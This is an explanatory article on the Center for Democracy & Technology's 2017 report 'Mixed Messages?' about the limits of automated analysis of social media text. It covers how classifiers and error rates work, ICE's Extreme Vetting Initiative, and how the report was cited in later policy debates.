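# "Mixed Messages?": the 2017 Center for Democracy &amp; Technology report on the limits of automated social media analysis

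## Why governments and companies wanted software to read social media posts, and how it worked

*Mixed Messages? The Limits of Automated Social Media Content Analysis* is a policy report by Natasha Duarte, Emma Llansó and Anna Loup about software that sorts the text of social media posts into categories such as hate speech or terrorist propaganda. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation in Washington, published it on 28 November 2017. The authors wrote for policymakers, many of whom were then calling for such software. They argued that it could not match people's nuanced reading of small numbers of posts when applied on a large scale, and they gave five limitations as reasons not to let it decide who may speak or who may enter a country. They took a second version, *Mixed Messages?* (2018), to the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency the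 following February. They wrote that version for researchers, hoping they would explain the technology to governments.

CDT is a nonprofit, nonpartisan organisation founded in 1994, according to the MacArthur Foundation's list of its grants to CDT, *Center for Democracy and Technology*. It campaigns for free expression online and tighter legal limits on government surveillance, so it already had a position on both halves of the report's subject. Llansó had worked there since 2009 and directed its Free Expression Project. Her work included defending the laws that shield platforms from liability for what their users post, according to the WashingTech Tech Policy Podcast (2017), which released an interview with her on the day the report came out. Duarte was a policy analyst and led the Digital Decisions Project, which pressed governments and businesses to be accountable for their automated systems,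 according to a profile for UNC Hussman's *Start Here / Never Stop Podcast*. Loup, of the University of Southern California, came to CDT through COMPASS, a fellowship that placed researchers at policy organisations, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Fellows*. Duarte and Llansó both held law degrees. The three drew on published research in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops computer methods for analysing or producing human language, for the technical side of their argument.

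### The demands of 2016 and 2017

Much of the pressure on platforms followed terrorist attacks. After the London Bridge attack in June 2017, the British prime minister, Theresa May, accused internet companies of giving extremist ideology "the safe space it needs to breed". The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point quoted her to Brian Fishman, who managed counterterrorism policy at Facebook, and asked him whether the industry was doing too little. Companies also had a commercial motive. Some advertisers had pulled their spending from YouTube because they feared for their brands, as Mobile Marketing Magazine reported in *YouTube says its tech now catches most terrorist videos before humans do* (2017). In June, YouTube announced a plan against extremist videos.

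Duarte and colleagues wrote that policymakers routinely called on companies to find and take down hate speech, harassment and "fake news" or disinformation, as well as terrorist content. Identifying these takes different kinds of information. Whether a message is harassment depends on who sends it to whom and how often, while recognizing disinformation requires facts that appear nowhere in the story's text.

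Officials also wanted to mine social media for law enforcement and immigration decisions, as in the US government's "Extreme Vetting Initiative". A mistaken label could then lead to someone losing a visa or being visited by the police, whereas a mistake in content moderation (a platform's enforcement of its rules on what users may post) would usually lead to the loss of a post or an account. "Mixed Messages?" discusses both uses together because the same kinds of tools were offered for each.

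Governments remained interested after the report appeared. In *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, David Kaye (2018), then the United Nations' special rapporteur on freedom of expression, described states pressing for fast automated moderation of child abuse images, terrorist material, copyright infringement and "extremist" or "hateful" content. He gave the example of a March 2018 European Commission recommendation that asked platforms to use automatic filters against terrorist content and suggested human review in some cases to offset the filters' errors.

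### The case for automation

Supporters of automation first pointed to the volume of material. Nearly 2 billion people used Facebook each month in mid-2017 and posted in more than 80 languages, according to Bickert and Fishman (2017) in *Hard Questions*, the company's series of posts on policy. Facebook had more than 150 counterterrorism specialists, who together spoke nearly 30 languages. YouTube users uploaded over 400 hours of video every minute, or over 576,000 hours a day. Watching each day's video once would take at least 72,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

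Speed was another reason to use software. Companies wanted to find terrorist material before any user saw it, so they could not wait for complaints. Fortune (2017) reported that in June 2017 Facebook itself was finding more than half of the accounts it removed for terrorism. Bickert and Fishman (2017) wrote in *Hard Questions* that by November the company was detecting 99% of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content it removed before any user flagged it, and was removing 83% of later copies of known items within an hour of upload. YouTube's comparable figure for extremist videos detected before a user flagged them was 83% in September, up from 75% in August, after it had trained its system on more than a million staff-reviewed videos.

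All the "before any user flagged it" percentages are shares of what the company removed. They don't show how much terrorist material stayed up, or how many of the removed items were news reports about a terrorist group or protests against it. Facebook also did not separate out the contribution of text analysis. Bickert and Fishman credited the 99% mainly to photo and video matching together with machine learning on text, and five months earlier they had described the text work as an experiment.

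In *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online*, YouTube claimed that in many cases its systems had "proven more accurate than humans at flagging videos that need to be removed". Huddleston's *YouTube Is Using Machine Learning to Combat Terror Content* (2017) dates the announcement to 1 August 2017. YouTube published no error rate for the software or for the people. The following year, Kaye wrote in paragraph 14 of his report that companies considered the volume of harmful content far beyond the capacity of human moderators, and that some platforms credited AI with a higher accuracy rate than human decision-makers. He went on to warn that automated moderation struggles with context.

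The companies conceded much of this. Bickert and Fishman wrote in June that algorithms were "not yet as good as people" at understanding context. A photograph of an armed man waving an ISIS flag, for example, might be recruiting material or might illustrate a news story. In November they added that a system built to find one group's propaganda might fail on another's because the language and style differed. CDT and Facebook disagreed less than it may seem, since both wanted people to review hard cases. CDT mainly objected to policymakers who took the companies' successes, many of them with images and video, as evidence that software could also judge what people meant by what they wrote.

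### Keyword filters, file matching and classification

In 2017, "automated detection" referred to three techniques with little in common. The oldest is the keyword filter, which blocks a post or sends it for review if it contains a word on a fixed list. A filter for "vermin" catches a pest control advertisement but misses "verm1n". *The History of Automated Text Moderation* (2023) notes that many platforms nonetheless kept such lists for a few sensitive terms.

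Matching identifies copies of files that somebody has already judged. When reviewers remove a propaganda video, the company converts the file into a string of digits, a "hash", which Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) likens to a fingerprint. The system then compares the hash of each new upload with the stored ones. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes so that each company could recognise videos the others had removed. The database covered photos and videos in 2017, and by late 2018 Facebook was also hashing audio and text. Matching is fast and can be very reliable at detecting copies, but it doesn't assess meaning. It will therefore match the same footage when a news organisation uploads it, and it can't detect a video that no reviewer has seen.

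Most of what people write is new, however, and for new text a platform needs a text classifier. This is a program that assigns a text to a category, such as "hate speech" or "not hate speech", based on its resemblance to earlier examples.

### How a classifier of 2017 worked

To build a classifier for hate speech, a platform might collect several thousand posts, including this invented one: "These refugees are vermin, send them home".

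Somebody has to define the category first. Suppose the platform prohibits posts that demean people for their race, religion or national origin. Being a refugee is none of these, so the platform has to decide whether the rule covers refugees. It decides that it does and writes this into its instructions.

Next, people label the posts. Three coders read the instructions and then the example. Two label it hate speech, while the third considers it a harsh opinion about immigration policy. The post enters the data set as hate speech because the majority chose that label. The developers then set aside some of the labelled posts, including our example, for testing and train the classifier on the rest.

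A statistical model takes numbers as input, so the developers turn each post into a list of numbers, called features. The simplest method, called a "bag of words", counts how often each word in the vocabulary occurs in the post and ignores the order. Our example becomes a list with a 1 for "these", "refugees", "are", "vermin", "send", "them" and "home" and a 0 for every other word. Developers could also add features such as the amount of punctuation or capital letters.

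Fitting the model means finding a weight for each feature. In logistic regression, a common choice, the model adds up the weights of the words present, together with a constant *b*, and converts the total *z* into a probability *p*:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … and *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *x* is the count of a word and *w* is its weight. A fitting procedure adjusts the weights until the probabilities for the training posts are as close as possible to the human labels (1 for hate speech, 0 for anything else). Suppose it sets the weights at 2.1 for "vermin", 0.6 for "refugees", 0.4 for "them", 0.2 for "send", and zero for the other words in the example, with a constant of −2.0. The total is 1.3, which gives a probability of about 0.79.

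The classifier produces a score, and the platform has to choose the threshold above which it will act. The classifier flags the example if the threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.8. A cautious platform might automatically remove only posts with very high scores and send those with middling scores to human reviewers.

A second invented post reads: "They call refugees vermin and scum. Shame on them." If "scum" has a weight of 1.5, "shame" has −0.3, and the other new words have zero, this post scores 0.91. The protest is rated more hateful than the insult, so any threshold that flags the insult will also flag the protest. More training data might change the weights, but a model that only adds up word weights cannot represent who is calling whom what.

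From 2013 developers could improve on word counts by using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The numbers are calculated from the words that appear near it in a very large body of text, so words with similar meanings get similar numbers. A classifier could average the embeddings of the words in a post and learn from the average. This reduced the need for labelled data, because a model trained on posts with "vermin" had some ability to recognise "parasites" even if that word never appeared in the labelled posts. Embeddings helped much less with sentence structure. Classifiers of this kind still made mistakes with negation ("is an idiot" against "is not an idiot"), misspellings and insults made of harmless words, according to *The History of Automated Text Moderation*. Perspective, a tool from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scores comments for "toxicity",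 came out in 2017. Large language models, which can classify posts from written instructions alone, came later.

### Counting the errors

Testing uses the posts that the developers set aside. Because people have labelled them, the developers can compare each label with the classifier's verdict. Imagine 1,000 such posts, 100 of them hate speech:

| | Hate speech, according to the coders | Acceptable, according to the coders |
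|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the post | 80 | 40 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 20 | 860 |

The 40 acceptable posts that the classifier flags are false positives. The 20 prohibited posts that it misses are false negatives; our refugee example would be one of them at a threshold of 0.8. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are prohibited, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of prohibited posts that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Testing cannot determine which error matters more, because that is a policy question.

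Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that agree with the coders, is 94% in this example. It is a poor guide to performance because 90% of the posts are acceptable, so a program that flagged nothing would score 90%.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all posts that are prohibited. Test sets often contain a far higher share of prohibited material than a platform does. On 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are hate speech, the same classifier with the same error rates would catch 800 of the hate speech posts and wrongly flag 4,400 acceptable ones. Recall is still 80%, but precision drops to 15%, so more than five in six flags are mistakes.

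All these figures are calculated as if the coders' labels were correct, but the coders of the refugee post disagreed. Researchers therefore also report intercoder reliability, the extent to which different people give the same label to the same text. Raw agreement can also be misleadingly high. If two coders each mark 10 of 100 posts as hate speech, they might agree on 90 of the 100, but labeling at random in the same proportions would produce agreement on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

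Low reliability means that the classifier learns from inconsistent examples and that developers then test it against inconsistent answers. It also makes it harder to support the claim that software is more accurate than people. A company would need a set of correct answers that comes from neither the software nor the reviewers being compared, and for a question like whether a post is hateful, those answers can only come from other people.

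## The report's five limits and its recommendations

Duarte and colleagues set out five limits. One stems from disagreement between coders. The others concern the kind of text a tool was trained on, the people whose writing it handles badly, the vagueness of the categories, and how easily users can evade it.

### Tools do worse on unfamiliar text

A classifier's weights reflect which words went with which labels in one collection of posts. The weights stay the same when the classifier is used elsewhere, even if the words mean something different there. The classifier in the refugee example gave "vermin" a weight of 2.1. If a gardening forum used it, a post calling rats "vermin" would score about 0.52 from that word alone, compared with 0.12 for a post with no weighted words. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would send many gardeners' complaints about rats to the review queue.

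Duarte and colleagues therefore warned that a tool that is reliable in one domain (the platform, topic, language and community its text comes from) may not be reliable in another. *Social Media Monitoring* (Patel, Levinson-Waldman and colleagues, 2019), a Brennan Center for Justice study of the US Department of Homeland Security, cites a 2017 experiment with similar results. Dirk Von Grunigen and colleagues tested tools for sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, and found that tools trained for one domain performed poorly in others. Tweets are a difficult domain in themselves, because they are less grammatical than longer texts and full of abbreviations, hashtags and odd capitals.

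The limit matters most to organisations that can't build their own tools. According to New America's *The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation*, a think-tank chapter that draws heavily on the report, large platforms often get better results because they train their tools on the kind of content they will have to judge. Smaller platforms may buy off-the-shelf tools, whose reliability across different platforms is limited. A law requiring every platform to filter would therefore produce more mistakes on the small ones. In *Internet Platforms*, a 2018 essay for the Hoover Institution, Keller expected such companies to accept many false positives to avoid liability for what they missed.

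An immigration agency is in an even worse position because its applicants write in many languages on many platforms. The problem also extends beyond text. *Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021), CDT's later report on images, video and audio, lists poor performance on unfamiliar material first among the limits it describes.

### Some groups bear more of the errors

Duarte and colleagues gave two reasons why automated decisions might do the most harm to people who already face discrimination. One is that tools can amplify bias in the language they learn from. In the refugee example, "refugees" had a weight of 0.6 because the word appeared more often in hateful posts than in others. A post reading "Refugees welcome" would score 0.20, compared with 0.12 for a post with no weighted words. That wouldn't get it flagged, but the same weight could push a borderline post over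 the threshold. The people most likely to write about refugees include refugees and those who help them.

Something similar may have happened on Twitter, where users noticed that searches for hashtags such as #gay and #bisexual returned suspiciously few results. According to New America, the company blamed an outdated algorithm that had wrongly classed posts with these hashtags as potentially offensive.

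Coders can also introduce bias when they label the data. Testing intercoder reliability catches some of this bias, but it can't correct a prejudice that most of the coders share. If every coder misreads a dialect expression as a threat, they agree perfectly and the classifier learns the mistake.

The other reason is that training data contains too little writing by some groups. If a dialect's words hardly appear there, the model has no good basis for weighting them. Su Lin Blodgett and Brendan O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, looked for this effect in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. They tested software that identifies which language a tweet is in, a task that should be far easier than recognising hate speech. The software recognised tweets as English less often when their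 wording was typical of African American English than when it was typical of white Americans' English.

Patel and colleagues reproduce an example in which one tool classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!!" as Danish with 99.9% confidence. The confidence is as worrying as the error, because a platform that sends only low-confidence results to human reviewers would not have sent them this one.

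The experiment supports the claim about accuracy better than the claim about censorship. A system that mistakes an English post for Danish might apply the wrong classifier to it, or apply none, and then the post could escape moderation. To show that a tool silences one group more than another, researchers have to compare how often it wrongly flags permitted posts by each group, which a test of language identification doesn't do.

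The report also argues that NLP tools do worse in languages other than English, because developers have built them mostly for English and languages with little presence on the internet offer less text to train on. New America, following the report, concluded that companies should limit the use of these tools in moderation decisions that apply worldwide. Keller cites the report for the related point that filters do poorly in languages their developers don't speak.

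The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the report under a 2017 case in which Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", and the police arrested him. No classifier had labelled him a threat, but one given the mistranslation could easily have done so.

### Vague categories

Coders can't label posts consistently without a clear definition, and Duarte and colleagues complained that debates about moderation and social media mining seldom supplied one. A minister can demand the removal of "extremist" content without deciding whether that includes a speech by a banned party's lawyer or a historian's quotation from a manifesto. The developer then has to decide, or the coders do, one post at a time. Either way, unelected people settle a question of law or policy, and their decision is hard to see once it is encoded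 in the model's weights.

Automation has worked better where the category is clear. New America gives child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement as examples, since both have large collections of known items and fairly definite boundaries. Policymakers can infer little from this success about how well automation would handle hate speech, which varies by region and by the group it targets.

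The categories are even vaguer in immigration, where officials may have to judge whether somebody threatens public safety or whether information is "derogatory". Because no one can measure these things directly, Patel and colleagues expected developers to use proxies, which are traits that are easier to observe and that developers hope accompany the threat. A proxy may reflect a stereotype and have little to do with the danger. US border officers had already questioned Muslim travellers about their religious practice to assess risk, and a developer could easily build the same assumption into software.

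Better definitions would at least make the policy choice explicit, but they may not produce agreement. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI has since reported a researcher's warning that coders given more precise definitions of hate speech may simply suppress their own views to give the "right" answer. Many questions of speech also have no settled answer. Keller observed that even old legal doctrines such as defamation still generate enough disputes to keep law firms in business.

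### What 80% accuracy means in practice

Duarte and colleagues argued that the accuracy and intercoder reliability in published studies were too low to justify widespread use of the tools for consequential decisions. Patel and colleagues later cited the report, along with three other studies, for accuracy rates of around 80% for the best tools and 70–75% for other top-rated ones. Keller also later cited the report, giving a range of 70–80% for commercially available tools.

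Of the three additional studies that Patel and colleagues cite, one reached 80% at telling hate speech from general profanity, and another averaged 76% at classifying hate speech on Twitter. The third reached 71.2% at rewriting slang and abbreviations as standard English, which doesn't involve judging content. These figures are rough indications and don't show how a particular product would perform on a particular platform.

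"Mixed Messages?" points out that "accuracy" here means only agreement with a human's label. If a majority of coders decided that label, a tool's answer counts as an error when it matches the minority's label.

An accuracy of 75–80% means that a fifth to a quarter of all verdicts are wrong, including verdicts to leave a post alone. Keller misread it as meaning that "one time in four or five they take down the wrong thing". The share of takedowns that are wrong depends on how common the targeted content is (the base rate), and it can be far higher.

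Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform runs a tool on 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are prohibited. The tool correctly classifies 80% of the prohibited posts and 80% of the permitted ones. It therefore flags 8,000 of the 10,000 prohibited posts, but also 198,000 of the 990,000 permitted ones. Its precision is 8,000 out of 206,000, or about 4%. If the platform deleted every flagged post, about 24 of every 25 deletions would be mistakes, and 2,000 prohibited posts would still be up.

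The same tool does much better or worse as the base rate changes:

| Prohibited share of 1,000,000 posts | Prohibited posts flagged | Permitted posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400,000 | 100,000 | 80% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 180,000 | 31% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 198,000 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 199,800 | 0.4% |

The tool is 80% accurate in every row, but one takedown in five is a mistake only in the top row, where half of all posts break the rules. On a platform, the share of posts that break the rules is probably close to the shares near the bottom of the table.

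The illustration is harsh in assuming that a platform would have to accept a tool that flags a fifth of all permitted posts. A real platform could raise the threshold for flagging, which would flag fewer permitted posts but also catch fewer prohibited ones. But the tool would need a large improvement for half its flags to be correct. At a base rate of 1%, if it still caught 8,000 prohibited posts, it would have to leave more than 99% of permitted posts unflagged.

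Screening for dangerous people is even harder because they are so rare. According to Patel and colleagues, the US State Department planned to collect social media usernames from about 15 million visa applicants a year. A tool that classified each applicant once and wrongly flagged a fifth of the harmless ones would flag almost 3 million harmless people a year, no matter how many dangerous ones it found.

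### Evasion and missed meaning

Duarte and colleagues added that text filters remain easy to evade, a possibility not considered so far. In the earlier example, the insult about refugees scored 0.79. If its writer changes "vermin" to "verm1n", a classifier whose training data lacked that spelling gives the word no weight, and the score falls to 0.31, though human readers still understand the post.

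Developers can retrain the model on the new spelling, but some substitutions are much harder to handle. New America cites the report's example of white supremacists who used company names such as "Google" and "Yahoo" in place of ethnic slurs. If the model gives "Google" a high weight, it will flag people discussing search engines, but otherwise it will miss the slur. Telling the two uses apart requires the rest of the sentence and often the rest of the conversation, which a model that adds up word weights can't represent. By the time developers have found enough examples to retrain it, the group may have moved on to another word.

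Many people mislead filters without trying to. Keller cites the report on sarcasm and jokes, in which people say one thing and mean another. Patel and colleagues describe a Florida police department that searched social media for bomb threats and found people praising "bomb" pizza. That was a keyword search, and a classifier trained on enough food reviews would probably have done better. A reaction can be harder to interpret than a word. If somebody clicks "love" on an article about the FBI persuading isolated young Muslims to make statements in support of ISIS, they might be expressing approval of the FBI, gratitude to whoever posted the article, or sympathy for a friend whose family was affected.

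"Mixed Messages?" holds that people can parse meaning far better than automated tools. That is true of people who know the language and the setting, but not of everyone who might review a post. In 2012, US border agents refused entry to a British traveller who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", which was slang for partying, and "dig up Marilyn Monroe's grave", a joke from a television show. People could have made this mistake without an algorithm. The case for human judgement is therefore a case for using reviewers who know the language and the setting, and they are scarcer and more expensive.

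### Human review and the questions to ask

The main safeguard Duarte and colleagues proposed was human review of flagged content, which they considered essential for avoiding over-censorship. A reviewer can look at the conversation around a post or the accused person's history, and can recognise a joke. New America notes that building assumptions about users into the software instead could lead to discriminatory enforcement.

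Human review can restore permitted posts that the tool has wrongly flagged, but it can't catch the prohibited posts the tool has missed, because nobody looks at those. In the illustration with a base rate of 1%, reviewers who spent 30 seconds on each of the 206,000 flagged posts would need about 1,700 hours, and only one post in 26 would be a real violation. A tired reviewer who has learned to expect false alarms may start to allow every post, while one who assumes that the software is usually right may confirm whatever it flags.

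Keller agreed that human review is better than relying on machines alone, but objected that platforms with human reviewers were already removing too much. A company that faces legal risk has an incentive to take down anything doubtful, whether people or machines review it. And when platforms feed reviewers' mistakes back into a filter, the filter can repeat each mistake every time someone posts the same thing. On this view, human review needs support from rules that also give companies a reason to avoid wrongful removals, or at least give users a way to appeal.

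The policy paper also had advice for those deciding whether to adopt a tool. Duarte and colleagues ended it with recommendations for policymakers and developers, together with a set of questions to help policymakers evaluate what was on offer. The five limits already suggest much of what an official would want to ask a vendor:

- On what platforms, topics and languages did you train and test the tool, and how do they compare with the posts we want to analyse?
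- What are the false positive and false negative rates for each dialect and language group, as well as overall?
- What definition did the coders work from, and does it match our law or policy?
- How often did the coders agree, and what precision do you expect at the base rate we will face?
- How does performance hold up when users try to evade the tool, and who reviews its output before anyone acts on it?

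A vendor that offered only a single accuracy figure would not have answered any of these questions. Developers should count false positives and false negatives as well as overall agreement with humans. New America, drawing on the report, adds that they should consider what these numbers mean for real people's expression. How much each kind of error matters depends on where the tool is used. A platform might accept more false positives if users can quickly get a post restored, but an immigration agency has less justification for accepting them, because a refused applicant may never learn which post caused the refusal.

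### The 2017 and 2018 versions

The two versions make the same central criticism but ask different people to act on it. The 2017 version asks policymakers to read the paper and question vendors.

For the 2018 conference, Duarte and colleagues addressed researchers and technical experts. They described a "knowledge gap" between the data scientists who studied NLP and the policymakers who wanted it widely adopted, and said that researchers had to communicate the five limits. Their closing recommendations were about how NLP researchers could bridge that gap. They also named the likely harms more directly, as overbroad censorship and biased enforcement of laws or terms of service, and extended the warning to decisions about government benefits. The version in the proceedings is one page long.

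It made sense to address researchers, because they knew how badly a classifier could fail outside its test set and officials often didn't. But Keller pointed out that platforms had political and commercial reasons to advertise what their filters could do, because impressive technology helped them stave off regulation and might also support their advertising or other products. Researchers who explained error rates to legislators were therefore competing with companies that had much more to gain from being believed.

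## How the report was used in policy debates from 2017 to 2026

CDT soon used the report to argue against the Extreme Vetting Initiative, a plan by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to use software to evaluate visa applicants and identify people to deport.

### What ICE asked contractors to build

ICE, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), already screened visa applicants with a system called PATRIOT. According to *The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma 2019), PATRIOT checked each applicant against government databases using fixed rules and returned either a red light, which recommended refusal, or a green light. An officer reviewed every result before sending it to the consulate.

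In contract documents in June 2017 and at an industry day in July, ICE asked for machine learning software that would produce the same red and green lights from far more material, including blogs, news reports, academic websites and posts on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn. The software was to estimate each applicant's probability of becoming a "positively contributing member of society" and assess whether they intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts after arriving. Both tests came from President Trump's first travel ban, issued in January 2017. The order that replaced it in March had already dropped the phrase about positive contribution.

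Sharma describes a training process in which a person would tell the model whether each red or green light was correct. That person can look up the answer for a database match but not for whether a stranger will contribute to society, so the model would have learned to reproduce the opinions of whoever marked its answers.

ICE also required at least 10,000 investigative leads a year, regardless of how many people warranted investigation. If only 500 did, a contractor with flawless software would still have to name 9,500 others.

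### The campaign against it

DHS received two letters on 16 November 2017, twelve days before CDT published its report. In one, 54 technical experts wrote that "no computational methods can provide reliable or objective assessments" of the traits ICE wanted to measure. The experts also expected a very large number of false positives, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's press release about both letters, *Tech Experts & Civil Rights Groups to DHS* (2017).

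The other was signed by CDT and 55 other civil society organisations (Brennan Center for Justice, 2017). The signatories pointed out that no American law defines a "positively contributing" person. They argued that terrorist attacks are too rare to provide enough examples to train a model, so a developer would probably use proxies, such as income as a measure of someone's contribution. They also cited Blodgett and O'Connor's study of African American English, which the CDT report relies on too.

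Beyond accuracy, the organisations objected that people who knew the government was reading their posts would censor themselves, as would their friends and relatives in the United States. ICE had told one vendor that it wanted material from Facebook, even though Facebook had closed off the technical access needed to collect it. When another vendor asked whether the software would continuously vet permanent residents as well as visa holders, ICE put off answering.

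Duarte brought the report into the campaign with the Center for Democracy & Technology's *DHS Visa Lifecycle Vetting Initiative* (2018), an 8 March letter to Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee that used the programme's new name. She cited the report for two claims: that automated tools can't reliably interpret a post's meaning or its author's intent, and that most of them work only on English. For the claim about discrimination she cited Blodgett and O'Connor directly, but she misreported as "accuracy" one tool's 99.9% confidence that its input was Danish. She also called any tool built for this purpose "inherently inaccurate and biased", which the report's evidence can't establish, because published error rates for existing classifiers don't show that every future one will fail. Her better argument was that nobody could train a reliable model to predict an outcome that had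 no objective or legal definition.

### What became of the automated part

In May 2018 ICE dropped the machine-learning requirement, as Human Rights Watch reported in *US Immigration Officials Pull Plug on High-Tech 'Extreme Vetting'* (2018). In the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Thompson Statement on ICE Abandoning its Extreme Vetting Program* (2018), Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat and the first addressee of Duarte's letter, said he was glad that DHS and ICE had "agreed with us".

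ICE gave a different reason, which was that it had found no "out of the box" product that could do the monitoring it wanted. According to Sharma, ICE did not acknowledge its critics' concerns, but the department backed down in the face of widespread outrage from technologists, rights organisations and members of Congress. The report was a small part of that pressure and arrived after the campaign had begun, so there is little basis for crediting it with the result.

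The programme continued, and General Dynamics won a $113 million contract to supply 180 analysts to screen the social media activity of people DHS had already identified as leads. Using human analysts met the objection that software can't interpret posts, but it didn't address self-censorship. ICE had given the state of the market as its reason for dropping the software, so it could ask for the software again once somebody built it. Sharma thought the request had probably encouraged companies to try to build it.

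DHS had its own evidence that the posts might be of little use, whether people or software read them. In *Social Media Monitoring*, Patel and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice describe 2016 pilot programmes in which USCIS, the department's citizenship and immigration service, screened about 12,000 refugee applicants and 1,500 applicants for other immigration benefits. USCIS reported that social media helped in "a small number of cases", mostly by suggesting further questions. In three of the four programmes for refugees, applicants' accounts showed no clear link to a security concern, even when other checks had flagged the applicants as possible threats.

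Officers often couldn't tell whether an account belonged to the applicant. None of the report's five limits covers this problem, and a perfect text classifier would not solve it. The pilots show that DHS was planning to automate a process it had not yet made work by hand. They don't prove that social media never contains useful evidence, since officers may have been reading the wrong accounts or posts in languages they didn't know. One ICE official still defended the effort on the grounds that "you never know, the day may come" when social media would reveal someone government databases had missed.

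### Who cited the report, and for what

In April 2018, within five months of the report's publication, Kaye (2018) cited it twice in one paragraph about moderation tools in a United Nations report, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the promotion and protection*. The first citation supports a list of techniques, from keyword filters to natural language processing. The second supports the claim that language tools are hard to apply to extremist material without clear rules or human evaluation, because judging such material usually requires context.

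Kaye connected this technical point to human rights law. Under the treaty he was applying, a state may restrict speech only as far as necessary, and only through a law precise enough to separate lawful expression from unlawful. He thought companies should hold their own rules to the same standards. A category so vague that trained coders can't apply it consistently would have trouble meeting the requirement of precision, whatever software enforced it.

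Kaye's report to the General Assembly that August, on artificial intelligence, makes several of the same points in paragraphs 13 to 16 without citing CDT. He warned that biased training data puts vulnerable groups at a disadvantage, and gave the example of DeepText, an Instagram tool that treated "Mexican" as a slur because the word often appeared near "illegal" in its data. He added that human reviewers tend to defer to a machine's decision because they assume it is objective, which weakens the safeguard CDT relied on most. He may have had the CDT paper in mind, but he supported these paragraphs with other sources, and the ideas were already widespread.

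Kaye was also more open than CDT to automation at the border. He suggested that a system that flagged travellers on objective grounds, such as visa status or criminal history, might leave less room for an officer's prejudices about religion or ethnicity, although the records could contain biases of their own. Such a system would be closer to PATRIOT than to the replacement ICE wanted.

Patel and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice cited the report's accuracy figures and its caveat about what "accuracy" measures. From the figures, they concluded that software would misinterpret 20–30% of the posts it analysed. This assumes that a tool would do as well on visa applicants' posts as on the test data in published studies. Given the report's warning about unfamiliar text, the true figure could easily be higher. The study's other evidence also suggests a higher error rate. The best tools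 for judging whether a tweet was positive or negative averaged 65–71% accuracy, and a DHS official had praised the department's ability to search social media "by tone". Researchers' attempts to predict Twitter users' political ideology from their posts succeeded only 27% of the time.

New America relied on the report most heavily. Eight of the 18 notes to the chapter on limits in its 2019 study *Everything in Moderation* cite it, for points about off-the-shelf tools, the meaning of accuracy, evasion and several kinds of bias. The chapter also discusses transparency at length, but uses other sources for it. It cites two legal scholars, Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren, who doubted that opening up a classifier would make a company more accountable, because outsiders would face a mass of inputs and outputs that did not explain any particular decision. New America suggested that companies disclose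 more about their training data and give users proper notice and appeals, which would help someone whose post was removed more than an error rate would.

Keller's Hoover Institution essay also cites the report. Other appearances are weaker evidence of its influence. For example, VOX-Pol's online library has an entry for the report that only reproduces its summary.

### The same argument in Europe

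In September 2018, the European Commission proposed a regulation on terrorist content online. That December, the Center for Democracy & Technology published a joint letter, *Letter to Ministers of Justice and Home Affairs on the Proposed Regulation* (2018), whose signatories called for significant amendments and evidence-based measures. In February 2019, the signatories of another letter, Access Now's *Civil Society Letter to EP Terrorism Database* (2019), told the European Parliament that filters were "blind" to context. They cited the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses and reported that YouTube had deleted more than 100,000 of its videos.

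CDT had made a similar argument about text in 2017, but digital-rights groups had been making the case about context for years, so the similarity doesn't show that one group took the argument from another. The Syrian example also concerns video, on which the report offered little evidence. The regulation the EU adopted in 2021 doesn't require companies to use automated tools, but it gives them one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order, which rewards speed over careful reading.

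Concern about who is harmed by moderation errors has continued under the new law. In *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warns of over-removal and finds that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. The finding covers decisions by both people and software, so it can't show how much of the imbalance comes from classifiers.

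### From accuracy to prior restraint

An argument that software makes too many mistakes gets weaker as the software improves. Llansó addressed this in a 2020 article in *Big Data & Society*, "No amount of 'AI' in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem". A prior restraint stops speech before publication instead of penalizing it afterward. A filter that checks every upload makes all users wait for approval, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong, and it blocks posts before any court has considered whether they are unlawful. A more accurate filter would block fewer lawful posts, but every post would still need approval before publication.

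Kaye had raised the same worry in April 2018, when he warned that extending upload filters to terrorist material could produce "comprehensive and disproportionate regimes of pre-publication censorship". Child sexual abuse imagery is the hard case for this view, because platforms also detect it automatically and few people want them to publish it first and review it later. Kaye treated such images as manifestly illegal, unlike "extremist" material, which he said usually has to be judged in context. If he is right, the objection to prior restraint is strongest for the categories that CDT had called vague, and the two arguments support each other.

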